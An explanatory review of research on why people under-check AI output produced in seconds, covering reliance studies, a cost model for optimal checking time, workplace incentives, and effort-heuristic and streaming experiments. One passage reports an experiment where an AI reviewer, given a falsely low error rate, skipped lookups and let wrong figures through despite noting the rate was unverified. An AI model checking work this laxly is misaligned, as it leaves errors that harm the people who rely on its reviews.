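# Why users underinvest in checking AI output that took seconds to produce

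## What it means to check AI output, and what speed might change

Checking, or verifying, an AI system's output means comparing it with a source, a test or one's own work to find out whether it is right. Chatbots, coding assistants and similar tools now write in seconds what a person needs minutes or hours to check, and users often accept the result after a glance. Psychologists and human-computer interaction researchers study when and how well people check such output, and some of this work concerns speed. People may treat a page of text that appears at once differently from one they believe took an hour to write.

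An AI assistant might summarise a contract in eight seconds, while properly checking the summary against the contract, clause by clause, takes twenty minutes. The summary may leave out, say, a clause that automatically renews the agreement for another year. The chance of that omission is the same whether the reader only wants to know roughly what the deal covers or is about to sign it. The omission would hardly matter to the casual reader, but it could cost the signer a year's fees.

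Companies already sell AI summaries of agreements for people to use when they sign. Docusign (2026), which makes electronic-signature software, announced in January that signers would see a plain-language summary of an agreement and could ask the software questions, so that people can "sign faster, with confidence". In a survey published with the announcement, nearly 60% of people who regularly review or sign contracts admitted agreeing to terms they did not fully understand. Without a summary, then, many signers might not read anything at all.

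In a February 2025 report, Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, compared four legal AI tools with a group of lawyers. The tools answered between six and eighty times faster. For 20 summarising tasks, law firms had listed 197 points that a good summary needed. The best tool covered 77.2% of them, while the lawyers, writing their own summaries, covered 50.3%. One task concerned a new US rule on reporting suspicious transactions, in a document of more than 100 pages. The tools' common mistake was to omit the $5,000 threshold at which the duty to report begins. A reader cannot spot such an omission from the summary alone, because it reads just as smoothly without the figure. Vals AI recommended the tools for quick insights into a document, "followed by a more careful reading".

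### Scepticism, checking and reliance

Saying that a signer did or did not check the summary can mean several different things. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people handle wrong answers from AI, distinguishes scepticism, verification and reliance. Scepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or may need checking. Verification is comparing the answer with one or more other sources, and a person can attempt it without succeeding. Reliance is letting the answer affect a decision.

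A signer who wonders whether an AI summary of a contract has the right notice period is sceptical. Looking up the notice period in the contract is an attempted check, which succeeds if the summary was wrong and the signer notices. Signing based on the summary is reliance, and it is overreliance if the summary was wrong. These don't always occur together. A signer may doubt the summary but sign anyway because the other party is waiting. Another may reject the summary because it looks odd, without comparing any of it with the contract.

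Blanchard and colleagues also distinguish two sources of doubt. The first is output that looks wrong. One interviewee in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), for example, reported verifying answers only when they seemed wrong or unclear. The second is the reader's knowledge that a type of content, such as figures, citations or policy terms, is error-prone or high-stakes, which prompts doubt however plausible the output looks. Only the second would help a signer whose summary omits a clause without any sign that it is missing.

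Most research does not observe these steps separately. The review tabulates 18 studies, on topics from maze puzzles to management consulting. All 18 examine reliance, six also examine verification, and two examine scepticism, but none covers all three. Typically the researchers changed something meant to make people more doubtful or careful, recorded their final answers, and inferred the doubt or care from those.

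A user's decision is weak evidence of how much they checked, because very different amounts of checking can end in the same decision. If an AI summary of a contract is correct, a signer who spends twenty minutes confirming it and a signer who never opens the contract both sign, so they score the same on a measure of reliance. If the summary is wrong and both still sign, the first signer checked but missed the error, while the second never looked. These two failures need different remedies, but we can't tell them apart from the signature alone.

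Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, encountered this problem well before chatbots. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) had 88 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. The readings needed to verify a diagnosis stayed hidden until a student clicked on them, so the researchers could calculate what share of them each student had opened. At the end of the session the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 11 students followed it. Six of them had left some of the necessary readings unopened. The other five had opened every one, but when questioned afterwards, four of those five seemed to have looked without properly taking in what they saw. Counting only wrong decisions would not have shown this difference among the 11.

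Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, found a similar gap between checking and reliance with a language model. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions each, along with AI answers, half of which were wrong, and logged whether participants opened the links in an answer or searched the web. One group saw each answer as a diagram of claims, each with an uncertainty score. These participants opened links on about 32% of questions and searched the web on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% in a group that saw no uncertainty scores. Yet both groups agreed with the AI about 67% of the time. Another group saw the less certain words highlighted in red. Its members agreed with the AI more often, 73% of the time, with no significant drop in checking. The agreement rates alone would not have revealed the drop in checking in the diagram group, and might well have suggested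 a drop in the highlighting group that the logs do not show.

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that participants used the diagram to judge reliability without looking elsewhere, so it may have replaced checking for some people. Relying on the diagram is different from comparing an answer with a source, because the model supplied both the answer and the score. The researchers note that such scores are often overconfident.

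Opening links did not guarantee that people caught wrong answers either. People in the group without scores opened them on more than half of the questions and still adopted about half of the wrong answers. One participant reported verifying carefully through web search and feeling very confident, but got 50% right on two-option questions, the score expected from guessing.

Asking people how much they check is easier than logging their clicks but less informative. In the interviews for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 38% of participants said they always verify a language model's output, 51% said they do so selectively, and 11% said they never do. Those figures describe what people believe, or would like to believe, about their habits. Blanchard and colleagues recommend that researchers measure scepticism, verification and reliance separately, and distinguish attempted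 from successful verification.

### Three predictions about speed

If the contract summary took an hour to arrive instead of eight seconds, with the same wording and errors, would the reader check it more or less? There are at least three plausible answers.

People tend to judge a thing better when they think more effort went into it, which psychologists call the effort heuristic. If they also take little effort as a sign of poor quality, we would expect them to check the eight-second summary more. There is some evidence that the heuristic applies to AI answers. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that participants rated answers that began after two seconds as less thoughtful than answers that began after nine or twenty. In *Worth the Wait*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found that the same text won 57% of decisive votes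 against a rival answer when it unfolded on the screen and 29% when it appeared all at once. Both results concern what people thought of an answer, and don't establish whether a low opinion of a summary leads anyone to spend twenty minutes checking it against the contract.

People may instead keep their checking effort in proportion to the effort of production, and so check fast output less. This can be called the "proportional-effort hypothesis". Twenty minutes of checking can seem absurd for something that took eight seconds, and quite reasonable for something that took a colleague an afternoon. A signer could consider the summary slapdash and still feel that a long check would be out of proportion. Speed might also lower checking for a different reason, which is that people take it as a sign of competence. Finding that people check fast output less would not be enough to show which explanation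 is right.

The remaining possibility is that people decide how much to check based on the stakes and the error rate, and that speed matters only when it helps predict errors. For example, if an assistant that answers in eight seconds tends to skip the annexes and a slower one reads them, the fast summary deserves a longer check because it is more likely to have missed something, not because it took less effort. As Chen and colleagues point out, reasoning models are both slow and strong, while difficult questions draw long answers, which also take longer. So in ordinary use, a slow answer may be either more reliable or less reliable than a fast one. As for the stakes, one interviewee in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* reported being more likely to verify an answer when a mistake would have a greater impact.

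The table shows how much checking each account predicts for two summaries that are equally likely to contain an error, one produced quickly and one slowly.

| Summary and use | Little effort suggests poor quality | Checking in proportion to production effort | Checking follows stakes and error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight seconds, casual question | More than the slow summary gets | Less than the slow summary gets | Little or none |
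| One hour, casual question | Less than the fast summary gets | More than the fast summary gets | Little or none |
| Eight seconds, before signing | More than the slow summary gets | Less than the slow summary gets | Thorough |
| One hour, before signing | Less than the fast summary gets | More than the fast summary gets | Thorough |

Under either effort-based account, people may still check more before signing, since a reader could respond to both the stakes and how quickly the output was produced. To test for an effect of speed, an experimenter therefore has to hold the stakes and the error rate fixed, make sure participants do not believe the error rate has changed, and vary only how long the output seems to have taken to produce.

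Even then, a null result would be hard to interpret, because the same person might distrust the fast summary and also balk at a long check, and the two tendencies could cancel out. It would help to record both how good participants think the summary is and what they do with it. Evidence that people check more when the stakes are higher has to come from a different comparison, between the casual reader and the signer.

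If the proportional-effort hypothesis is right, most of the harm occurs in one row of the table, where a user relies on a fast summary before signing. For a casual question, a brief check is roughly appropriate because the stakes are low, even if the user keeps it brief because the summary took only eight seconds.

### Checking little and checking too little

People underinvest in checking when they spend less time on it than the chance and harm of an error justify. If most people spend thirty seconds checking the summary, we can call that too little only if we have a standard for how much is enough. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) derives such a standard from how often the tool errs, how long it takes to find an error, and how much harm an error does if it is still there when someone uses the output. By a standard of this kind, a casual reader who stops after thirty seconds may be checking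 about the right amount, and one who spends the full twenty minutes has probably wasted most of them.

The definition of underinvestment counts the harm that errors do to other people. Lijo imagines two analysts who each get an AI draft of a one-page brief that would take ninety minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft against the company filings behind it, fixes two wrong figures, and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it, and finishes in six, leaving both errors for somebody else to find. Saving twenty-eight minutes this way may be well worth it to the faster analyst, particularly if nobody traces the errors back, but it can still be underinvestment because the errors affect the people who use the brief.

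An error that gets past a user does not prove underinvestment, since even a sensible check has to stop somewhere and will miss things. Low rates of checking in an experiment do not prove it either. In the study by Villavicencio and colleagues, participants who saw no uncertainty scores did not open the links on about 44% of the questions. The researchers paid them by the hour, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The click logs are not enough to determine whether participants trusted the answers too much or reasonably checked less because little was at stake.

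Human factors researchers use "complacency" to mean insufficient monitoring of a machine that people trust, and whether they diagnose it has depended on the standard for sufficient monitoring. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes a model of how often an operator in a multi-task flight simulation should look at the automated task, and applies it to data from earlier experiments. People who worked with constantly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than the other participants, but they became more efficient over time, which does not fit the conclusion that complacency explained their poor monitoring.

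Lijo raises the same difficulty about a well-known experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a task chosen because the AI handled it badly. Consultants with access to the AI finished faster than those without it and were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. Too much trust would produce that pattern, but so would an accurate view of the AI's error rate combined with low stakes, which is plausible in an experiment. Lijo concludes that the published data are not enough to distinguish the two explanations. An experiment could distinguish them by varying the stakes or telling participants how often the AI was wrong on the task.

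## How much checking an output is worth

To set a standard for how much checking is enough, Lijo treats a check as a search for an error, which the draft contains with probability q. If there is an error, finding it takes κ (kappa) minutes on average, and repairing it takes another R minutes. An error that goes uncaught takes up c minutes of the user's or someone else's time.

Longer checks find more errors, but each extra minute adds less than the one before. Lijo takes the formula for this from the theory of search that the mathematician Bernard Koopman set out for the US Navy in 1946. After V minutes of checking, the probability that the user has missed an existing error is e^(−V/κ). If κ is 5 minutes, a user finds 63% of errors in 5 minutes, 86% in 10 and 95% in 15.

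The user's expected cost, in minutes, is then:

V + q × [(1 − e^(−V/κ)) × R + e^(−V/κ) × c]

The first term is the time spent checking, and the rest is the expected cost of errors, which the user either finds and repairs or misses. To find the best V, consider a user who has checked for V minutes and is wondering about one more. The chance that the draft still contains an undiscovered error is q × e^(−V/κ). If it does, another minute has roughly a 1 in κ chance of finding it, which would save c − R minutes. The extra minute is therefore worth spending until the chance of a remaining error falls to κ/(c − R). Lijo calls this threshold q†, and solving for V gives the rule:

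V* = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

If q starts below q†, even the first minute of checking is not worth the time it takes, so it is best not to check the output.

Suppose an error takes 5 minutes to find and 10 to fix, and 10% of drafts are wrong. The table applies the rule at three levels of stakes. Its last column is for a user who always stops checking after one minute, perhaps because the draft took only seconds to write.

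| Cost of an escaped error | Best checking time | Drafts with an escaped error | Expected total cost, best check | Expected total cost, one-minute check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 0 minutes | 10% | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 600 minutes | 12 minutes | 0.85% | 18 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 6,000 minutes | 24 minutes | 0.08% | 30 minutes | 492 minutes |

For the same draft, the one-minute habit does almost no harm at the lowest stakes but wastes more than seven hours on average at the highest.

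The rule does not include the time the AI took to write the draft. Lijo counts the minutes a user spends writing the request and waiting for the answer, but that time has passed before the check begins, and it adds the same amount to the total however long the check lasts.

When AI already drafts in minutes, faster drafting shortens the whole job only slightly. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, an expert needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review a draft, while GPT-5 wrote a draft in about 4.5. Lijo calculates that an expert who reviewed every draft would finish at most 3.6 times as fast, or 3.7 times if drafts were instant. Most of the remaining time is spent checking, so anyone who wants to go faster will be tempted to cut the checking.

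### When speed should change the check

Drafting time can still matter if it helps the user estimate a quantity in the rule, most obviously the error rate. When one model answers a set of similar questions, its slower answers tend to be worse. *U-Space* (2026) reports that, for three models on four benchmarks, the median wrong answer followed 1.33 to 4.79 times as much reasoning text as the median right one. But the two groups overlapped heavily, so length was a poor guide to whether any single answer was right. The usefulness of length also depends on the model. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), unusually long reasoning was a sign of failure for DeepSeek's R1 but hardly at all for one of the Qwen3 models.

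Choosing a slow mode over a fast one doesn't always get a user more accurate output. More reasoning generally improves performance, according to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), but too much can make it worse. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested AI tools on six kinds of document work common in financial firms. Having a tool cite its sources, state its confidence, and then reread and correct its own output took 2.3 times as long as the plain version. Accuracy rose in 4 configurations and fell in 11, a difference that could be due to chance.

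A slow answer may call for more checking or less, but the adjustment should usually be modest because the best checking time depends on the logarithm of the error rate. In the example, doubling the error rate adds about 3.5 minutes to the best check. Skipping the 12-minute check entirely would be justified only if a fast draft's error rate were about one-twelfth of the assumed 10%.

Production effort may be more informative when the author is a person. In *The Verification Bottleneck*, Achim (2026) models a journal editor who can see how ambitious a submission is but not how good the researcher is. Ambition helps the editor tell researchers apart because weaker ones find ambitious work harder to imitate. As AI makes production easier, imitation also gets easier, and ambition becomes a weaker sign of ability. Beyond some point, the amount of verified knowledge stops growing and may fall, even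 if the editor allocates reviewers' time as well as possible. Similarly, a manager may have learned, correctly, that colleagues who hand in long, detailed reports have usually done careful work, but this may not be true of reports that an AI wrote in a minute.

AI can also quickly write drafts that are longer than anyone asked for, which makes errors harder to find. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) gives an example in which half the documents are sound and the other half contain two false claims each. A reader wants at least an 80% chance that a document that passes the check is sound. The reader then needs to check 5 claims in a 10-claim document, but 40 in an 80-claim document.

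In Lijo's rule, a longer document means a higher κ, and as κ rises, the best checking time first increases and then falls to zero. If an escaped error loses the user 600 minutes, raising κ from 5 minutes to 20 lengthens the best check from 12 minutes to 22. At a κ of 40 minutes the best check is down to 16, and from 59 minutes upwards it is zero, because such a slow search isn't worth starting. A user who doesn't check a very long draft may therefore be making the right choice, at least if they can't ask for a shorter one.

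Fast drafting may also make repairs quicker, if the user can ask for a new version. This is a reason to check slightly more, since an error that is easy to fix is more worth finding. The effect is tiny when the stakes are high. Cutting R from 10 minutes to 1 lengthens the 12-minute check by about five seconds. The effect also depends on the new version being sound, and it may well contain an error of its own.

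A more promising use of speed is to ask for the answer twice and see whether the two versions agree. How much this helps depends on how often the second version repeats the first one's mistake. Suppose the second version never introduces a new error. If it repeats the mistake 10% of the time, two matching versions have only a 1.1% chance of being wrong, and the time worth spending on a check falls from 12 minutes to little more than one. If it repeats the mistake 60% of the time, a match lowers the chance of error only to about 6%, and the draft is still worth checking for 10 minutes.

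Repeated mistakes seem to be common. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, had Qwen3 models answer each problem eight times, with their reasoning mode on and off. On a set of mathematics problems, the smaller model made fewer mistakes with reasoning on, but two of its wrong answers to the same problem matched 51% of the time, compared with 38% with reasoning off.

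Asking a different model helps only partly, because it may make the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected from random guessing. This match was more frequent among more accurate models. The 60% figure covers only cases where both models were wrong. The second model may also be right, so the chance that it repeats a particular mistake is lower.

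Fast production could also justify less checking in another way. Lijo's rule values every minute of the user's time equally, but an AI may produce more drafts than its user can check, and then a minute spent on one draft is a minute taken from another. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models the whole economy around this shortage of human time for verification. If a minute is worth twice as much on some other draft, the best check in the example falls from 12 minutes to 9. This argument holds only if the other drafts are worth having without very careful checking; otherwise, the user should ask for fewer drafts.

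### Trusting the AI too much

Users rarely know the true error rate, so they act on a guess. Suppose the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the user believes it is wrong 1% of the time, and each error that escapes the check leads to 600 minutes of lost time. Following the rule, this user checks for 50 seconds when 12 minutes would be right. Errors now escape in 8.5% of drafts, ten times as many as with an accurate belief. The user spends about 12 minutes less on each draft, partly because undiscovered errors don't get repaired, but has a net loss of 33.5 minutes per draft once the escaped errors are counted. A manager who looks only at time spent per draft would rate this user above one who checks for the right amount of time.

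A user who underestimates the error rate by a factor of m but still does some checking loses κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes. Overestimating the rate loses less time, so Lijo's advice is to "be wrong in the paranoid direction". If the same user believed that every draft was wrong, they would check for about twice as long as they should and lose only 7 minutes.

A user who takes speed as a sign of competence would trust the output too much, and so might one who relies on published test scores. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models without internet access. The best one answered 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but when the models had to write out their answers, none scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness. A user who saw the multiple-choice score and expected written legal advice to be wrong about a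 tenth of the time would check it far too little.

Better AI doesn't necessarily mean fewer escaped errors, even if the user's beliefs are accurate. Under the rule, the user stops checking when the chance of a remaining error has fallen to q†, which does not depend on how good the AI is. In the example, cutting the AI's error rate from 10% to 1% shortens the best check from 12 minutes to less than one, but errors escape in 0.85% of drafts either way. Further improvements reduce escaped errors only once the AI's error rate is below 0.85%, when the user no longer checks at all.

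By contrast, if an error takes 2.5 minutes to find instead of 5, the best check of the original AI's drafts shortens from 12 minutes to 8, and half as many errors escape.

A user should stop checking once the AI's error rate is below q†, but it takes a lot of checking to establish that. By a standard statistical rule, if k carefully audited drafts in a row contain no errors, the user can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/k. The user therefore needs about 3/q† clean audits, all on the same kind of task. That is 29 drafts if an escaped error takes an hour to fix, 352 if it takes ten hours, and nearly 3,600 if it takes a hundred. Drafts that the user read without noticing a problem don't count as audits, so months of apparently trouble-free use may be very weak evidence that the error rate is below q†.

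### How far to trust the rule

This model makes assumptions that real work often breaks. It assumes that a draft contains at most one error that matters and is sound once repaired, and that the search follows Koopman's curve. It also assumes that the user decides in advance how long to check and tries to minimise the total cost, including any cost to other people.

Lijo examined what happens without some of these assumptions. With differently shaped search curves, the logarithmic formula fails and the rate of escaped errors no longer stays fixed as the AI improves. If users stop as soon as they find an error, that rate is only roughly constant, and slightly more errors escape when the AI is better. The rate is 0.84% when the AI is wrong 2% of the time and 0.60% when it is wrong 30% of the time. The result about over-trust holds for any search curve. A user who believes in a lower error rate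 never does better by checking longer, and never lets fewer errors escape.

The finding that drafting time is irrelevant is even more robust. For any search curve, the minutes already spent on drafting add a constant to the total, so they cannot change the best V. They matter only if they carry information or if the user's time is short, as in the cases above.

Lijo also ran an experiment, but its reviewers were AI systems, so it is not direct evidence about people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short briefs, each containing nine financial figures, and could look up the source of each figure in the companies' statements. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. At those rates, checking all nine figures is worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs are wrong.

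When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer made more lookups on average as the rate rose. The rule recommends lengthening checks gradually, but in 96% of reviews the reviewer checked either nothing or everything, switching at an error rate between 2% and 5%.

Lijo then told the reviewer that 3% of briefs were wrong when the real figure was 30%. In 29 of 40 reviews it looked up nothing, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. None got through when it knew the true rate. Based on the times given in its instructions, over-trust saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to missed errors. Each time a wrong figure got through, the reviewer had not looked up a line that would have exposed it. Telling the reviewer to treat the stated track record as unverified did not help much. In many reviews, it noted that the 3% was unverified and then checked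 nothing.

This shows that a language model can roughly follow a cost calculation when it is given the costs. People checking a draft at work rarely have those numbers, and may not follow the calculation even if they do.

### When someone else pays for the error

In workplaces, Lijo's least realistic assumption may be that users care about all the harm an error does. Suppose an error the user misses wastes 600 minutes, but only 60 of them are the user's, and colleagues or clients lose the rest. The best check for everyone together is then 12 minutes long, but the user alone does best by not checking at all. So even a user who knows the AI's error rate exactly may check far too little.

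Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) analyse this conflict between a worker and an institution in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. Their model is also mathematical, and they describe it as "structural rather than empirical". The worker chooses whether to do a task by hand or give it to an AI, and how much effort to put into verifying the result. Both sides want the task to succeed, but the institution has more at stake and bears only part of the burden of the worker's effort.

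In their main illustration, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success rather than failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, which gives the worker's effort only 30% of the weight the worker does. Suppose a worker is poor at spotting AI errors, and doing the task by hand takes slightly more than 1.4 units of effort. Delegating without checking is just worthwhile for this worker, because the chance of success falls by 10 percentage points, an expected loss of 1.4 units. The institution loses 2.6 units in expectation and gains only about 0.4 from the effort saved.

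If the task had required slightly less than 1.4 units of effort from this worker, they would have done it entirely by hand. A small difference in ability, including the ability to check, can thus change a worker's whole way of working. In the same illustration, consider workers for whom the task requires 1 unit of effort. Those whose checking ability is below about 0.35, on a scale from 0 to 1, do it by hand. Those just above that level give it to the AI and put in about three quarters of the maximum checking effort. They catch about a third of the AI's errors and succeed 74% of the time, slightly less than the 75% they would achieve by hand. The institution therefore gets slightly worse results from them than from colleagues who check too poorly to bother with the AI. When checking ability is above about 0.39, both the worker and the institution gain from using the AI.

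The switch is this abrupt partly because the worker's payoff in the model changes linearly with the share of work delegated, so delegating everything or nothing is always best. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that grows faster as the worker delegates more, some workers delegate only part of the work and the change becomes gradual, but the conflict of interest remains.

Better AI can make the conflict worse. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, poor checkers for whom the task takes between 0.7 and 1.4 units of effort switch from doing it by hand to delegating it unchecked, and their success rate falls from 75% to 70%. Overconfidence in the AI adds to the harm, but the result holds without it. Tight time limits also lead some workers who would have done the task by hand to delegate it unchecked.

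Catalini and colleagues describe a similar problem between firms and the public, in which a firm can profit from deploying AI agents that nobody has properly verified while others bear much of the risk. They propose liability rules that make firms bear more of that risk.

An institution can give workers a larger stake in getting the task right. Huang and colleagues find that a fixed transfer of this kind helps with some workers and backfires with others, partly because the institution gives up some of its own benefit. Paying workers directly for verification makes careful checking more common and shrinks the range of workers for whom AI lowers quality. But the institution has to know who actually checked, and it often can't tell from the final decision alone.

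## How people judge quality from the time something took

In Lijo's rule, the time an AI took to write a draft matters only if it helps predict errors. People seem to rely on production time even when it doesn't. They can't easily see how good a poem, a forecast or a contract summary is at a glance, but they can easily learn or guess how long it took to produce, so they may judge its quality by the time. Psychologists first studied this habit in judgments of art, and later researchers looked for it in judgments of websites, forecasting algorithms and chatbots.

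### Poems, paintings and armour

The term "effort heuristic" comes from *The Effort Heuristic* (Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues, 2004). In each of its three experiments, people judged the same work after hearing different accounts of how long it took to make. In one, participants rated a poem and estimated what a poetry magazine would pay for it. Those told that the poet had spent 18 hours on the poem liked it better and put a higher price on it than those told 4 hours.

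Another experiment used two paintings by the same artist. Half of the participants heard that one painting had taken 4 hours and the other 26, and the rest heard the reverse. People tended to prefer whichever painting they thought had taken longer and to think it was worth more. Participants who called themselves art experts relied on the hours about as much as everyone else.

The last experiment varied how clearly people could see the work. Participants rated images of medieval arms and armour, ending with a piece that had supposedly taken a blacksmith either 15 or 110 hours. They rated this piece higher when they believed it had taken 110 hours. The difference was bigger when the image was blurred, so people gave more weight to the hours when they couldn't see the work clearly.

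Someone who has only skimmed an AI summary of a contract is in much the same position as the people who were shown the blurred image. They can see that the prose is fluent, but not whether a clause is missing. If ambiguity strengthens the heuristic, the heuristic should have the most influence when readers are deciding whether to check the summary. Once they have compared every clause with the contract, they have much better evidence of the summary's quality than the eight seconds it took to produce.

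The original results have held up only partly. In *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*, Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023) repeated the poem and painting experiments, but not the armour experiment, with online participants. They confirmed the painting result but not the poem result, and a revised version of the poem experiment gave a mixed outcome.

One possible reason for the difference is that everyone in the painting experiment was told two production times and could compare them. Each reader of the poem was told only one, and few people know whether 4 hours is a long time to spend on a poem. If this explanation is right, production time should matter more to someone choosing between a fast and a slow answer than to someone who has only one answer.

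The heuristic also depends on what people think good work requires. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, led some participants to think that good art takes effort and others to think that it takes talent. Only the first group inferred high quality from long hours. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations*, report an "effort-derogation effect", in which effort counts against a work, for drawings from a test of everyday creativity. So people will not necessarily think less of a contract summary because it took eight seconds. That depends on whether they believe a good summary takes a long time, from a machine as well as from a lawyer.

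### Visible work and slow algorithms

In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) ran five experiments with simulated travel and dating websites. Some users waited while the site showed the work it was apparently doing, such as a list of the airlines it was searching. Others got identical results at once. Users sometimes preferred the slower site, provided that it showed them the work. They called this effect the labour illusion.

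Chen and colleagues report that users in these experiments valued the service more when it showed the search, but not when it searched more sites. When the service displayed its work for 10 to 60 seconds, users valued it more than after an equally long wait without a display, but they tended to value it less as the wait grew.

*Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 participants. People judged an algorithm's predictions to be less accurate when they took longer to arrive, and were less willing to rely on them. When the predictions came from a person, participants judged slower ones to be more accurate.

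Participants took slowness as a sign of effort from both people and algorithms. They thought prediction was hard for people, so a person who took longer seemed to be doing the job properly, but they thought it was easy for an algorithm and didn't take its extra effort as a sign of a better prediction. This explains why slowness didn't increase trust in the algorithm, but not why it reduced trust. Perhaps a machine that is slow at an easy job looks faulty.

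The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Buell and Norton's users saw work that could plausibly improve the result, since a site that searches more airlines may find a cheaper flight. Users who see only a pause before a forecast have to guess what it means. Even on the travel site, users disliked the wait itself and valued the display of work.

A fast answer from a chatbot could therefore seem either better or worse than a slow one. A signer who thinks summarising contracts is easy for an AI will find eight seconds normal and might worry about an answer that took an hour, while one who thinks it is hard may suspect that the eight-second summary skipped something. People's views of what is hard for an AI may also change as they see it do more, so results from 2020 on forecasting algorithms are a weak guide to how people regard a chatbot now.

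### A pause before the first word

Tan and colleagues tested this on 240 people who used AI assistants at least once a month. Each participant did three short tasks using a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4o. About half had creative tasks, such as inventing a slogan or filling a gap in an article. The others had advice tasks, such as finding what was missing from a memo that compared a promotion with a new job.

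The researchers set a pause of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before each answer began. Each participant got the same pause every time, so nobody could compare a fast version of the chatbot with a slow one. Once an answer began, it always appeared at the same speed. During the pause, participants saw only a pulsing cursor, with no message about thinking or searching.

On a seven-point scale, participants rated the answers' thoughtfulness 5.76 on average with a 2-second pause, 6.09 with 9 seconds, and 6.11 with 20. The average usefulness rating was also higher with a 9-second pause (6.44) than with a 2-second one (6.19). Neither rating differed significantly between 9 and 20 seconds. The effects are small, and all the groups rated the answers highly. The effects are also hard to attribute to the answers themselves, because the same model wrote them all.

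Afterwards, the researchers asked the 140 participants who had noticed a delay how it had affected them. About 45% said it made little or no difference, and 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Another 14% suspected a technical problem, and one participant with the 20-second pause wondered whether the internet had cut out. These conflicting interpretations may be why the longest pause did not improve participants' judgments any further.

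Tan and colleagues logged how often participants sent, edited or repeated a prompt, copied or pasted text, and started a new chat, and found that none of these varied significantly with the delay. About 90% of participants copied text at least once, and they did so about as readily from the "less thoughtful" fast answers as from the slow ones.

### The same answer, streamed or all at once

Tan and colleagues assigned low-stakes tasks, while Chen and colleagues studied people who had chosen to use a chatbot and typed in their own questions. Chen and colleagues' main data come from compar:IA, a French Ministry of Culture website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models side by side, and can vote for one or declare a tie.

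In March 2026 the site began storing answers to save money, and accidentally started a large randomised experiment on how answers appear. If a model had already answered the same opening prompt, the software randomly chose whether to generate a new answer or replay a stored one. The programmers meant replays to appear gradually, like fresh answers, but a quirk of the server cut the pauses short. The median replay finished in 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for a fresh answer to the same set of prompts.

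Replays won only 22% of the 474 votes that picked a winner between a replay and a fresh answer. When Chen and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt, being a replay lowered an answer's chance of winning such a vote by 25.8 percentage points. The site's designers had expected the opposite, that faster answers might seem more fluent or reliable.

The lottery rules out most differences between the visitors who saw replays and those who saw fresh answers, but the texts could still have differed. So Chen and colleagues also looked at 265 stored texts that had received votes both when streamed and when shown at once. These texts won 57% of the time when streamed and 29% when shown at once. Visitors also described the same text differently. When it appeared at once, they were 23 points less likely to call it complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial, and 7 points more likely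 to call it incorrect, relative to the answer beside it.

These numbers cover only the minority of visitors who voted for a winner. Across all 11,699 answers that could have been replays, a replay lowered the share that won a vote by only 1.5 points, from 11.2%, because most visitors never voted. The prompts were also unusual because several people had typed the same wording, such as a question about the capital of France. The ten most common prompts accounted for 62% of the answers. However, the penalty also appeared for answers longer than 1,500 characters, at an estimated 48 points, so it was not limited to one-line facts.

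Part of the penalty for replayed answers, which appeared at once, came from the contrast with a neighbouring answer that was still appearing. Visitors could give a thumbs-up to an individual answer, and they did so 5.6% of the time when both answers were fresh. The rate was 3.0 percentage points lower for a replay next to a fresh answer and 1.4 points lower for a replay next to another replay. An answer that appears at once therefore seems worse even without a slower one beside it, but by less. This fits the idea that people rely more on production time when they can compare it with something.

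If people were simply rewarding time, an answer that streamed more slowly should also have done better. Chen and colleagues tested this on 324,029 conversations in which both answers were fresh. Comparing slow and fast answers directly would be misleading, because some kinds of text take longer to generate, so they used slowdowns caused by congestion. When a model's answers to other visitors were unusually slow on a given day, its answer to any particular visitor tended to be slow too, whatever the question.

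Slower streaming did not detectably improve an answer's chance of winning. Estimates of the effect of doubling the time ranged from a loss of 5.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.4, so a large benefit is unlikely. Doubling the time made visitors about 1.3 points less likely to ask a second question, from a base of 23%. In 4.4 million replies from ChatGPT conversations, people were also less likely to continue after a slow reply. Neither result supports adding delays to make answers seem better, although a pause may have other uses in an interface.

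### Effort or ease of reading

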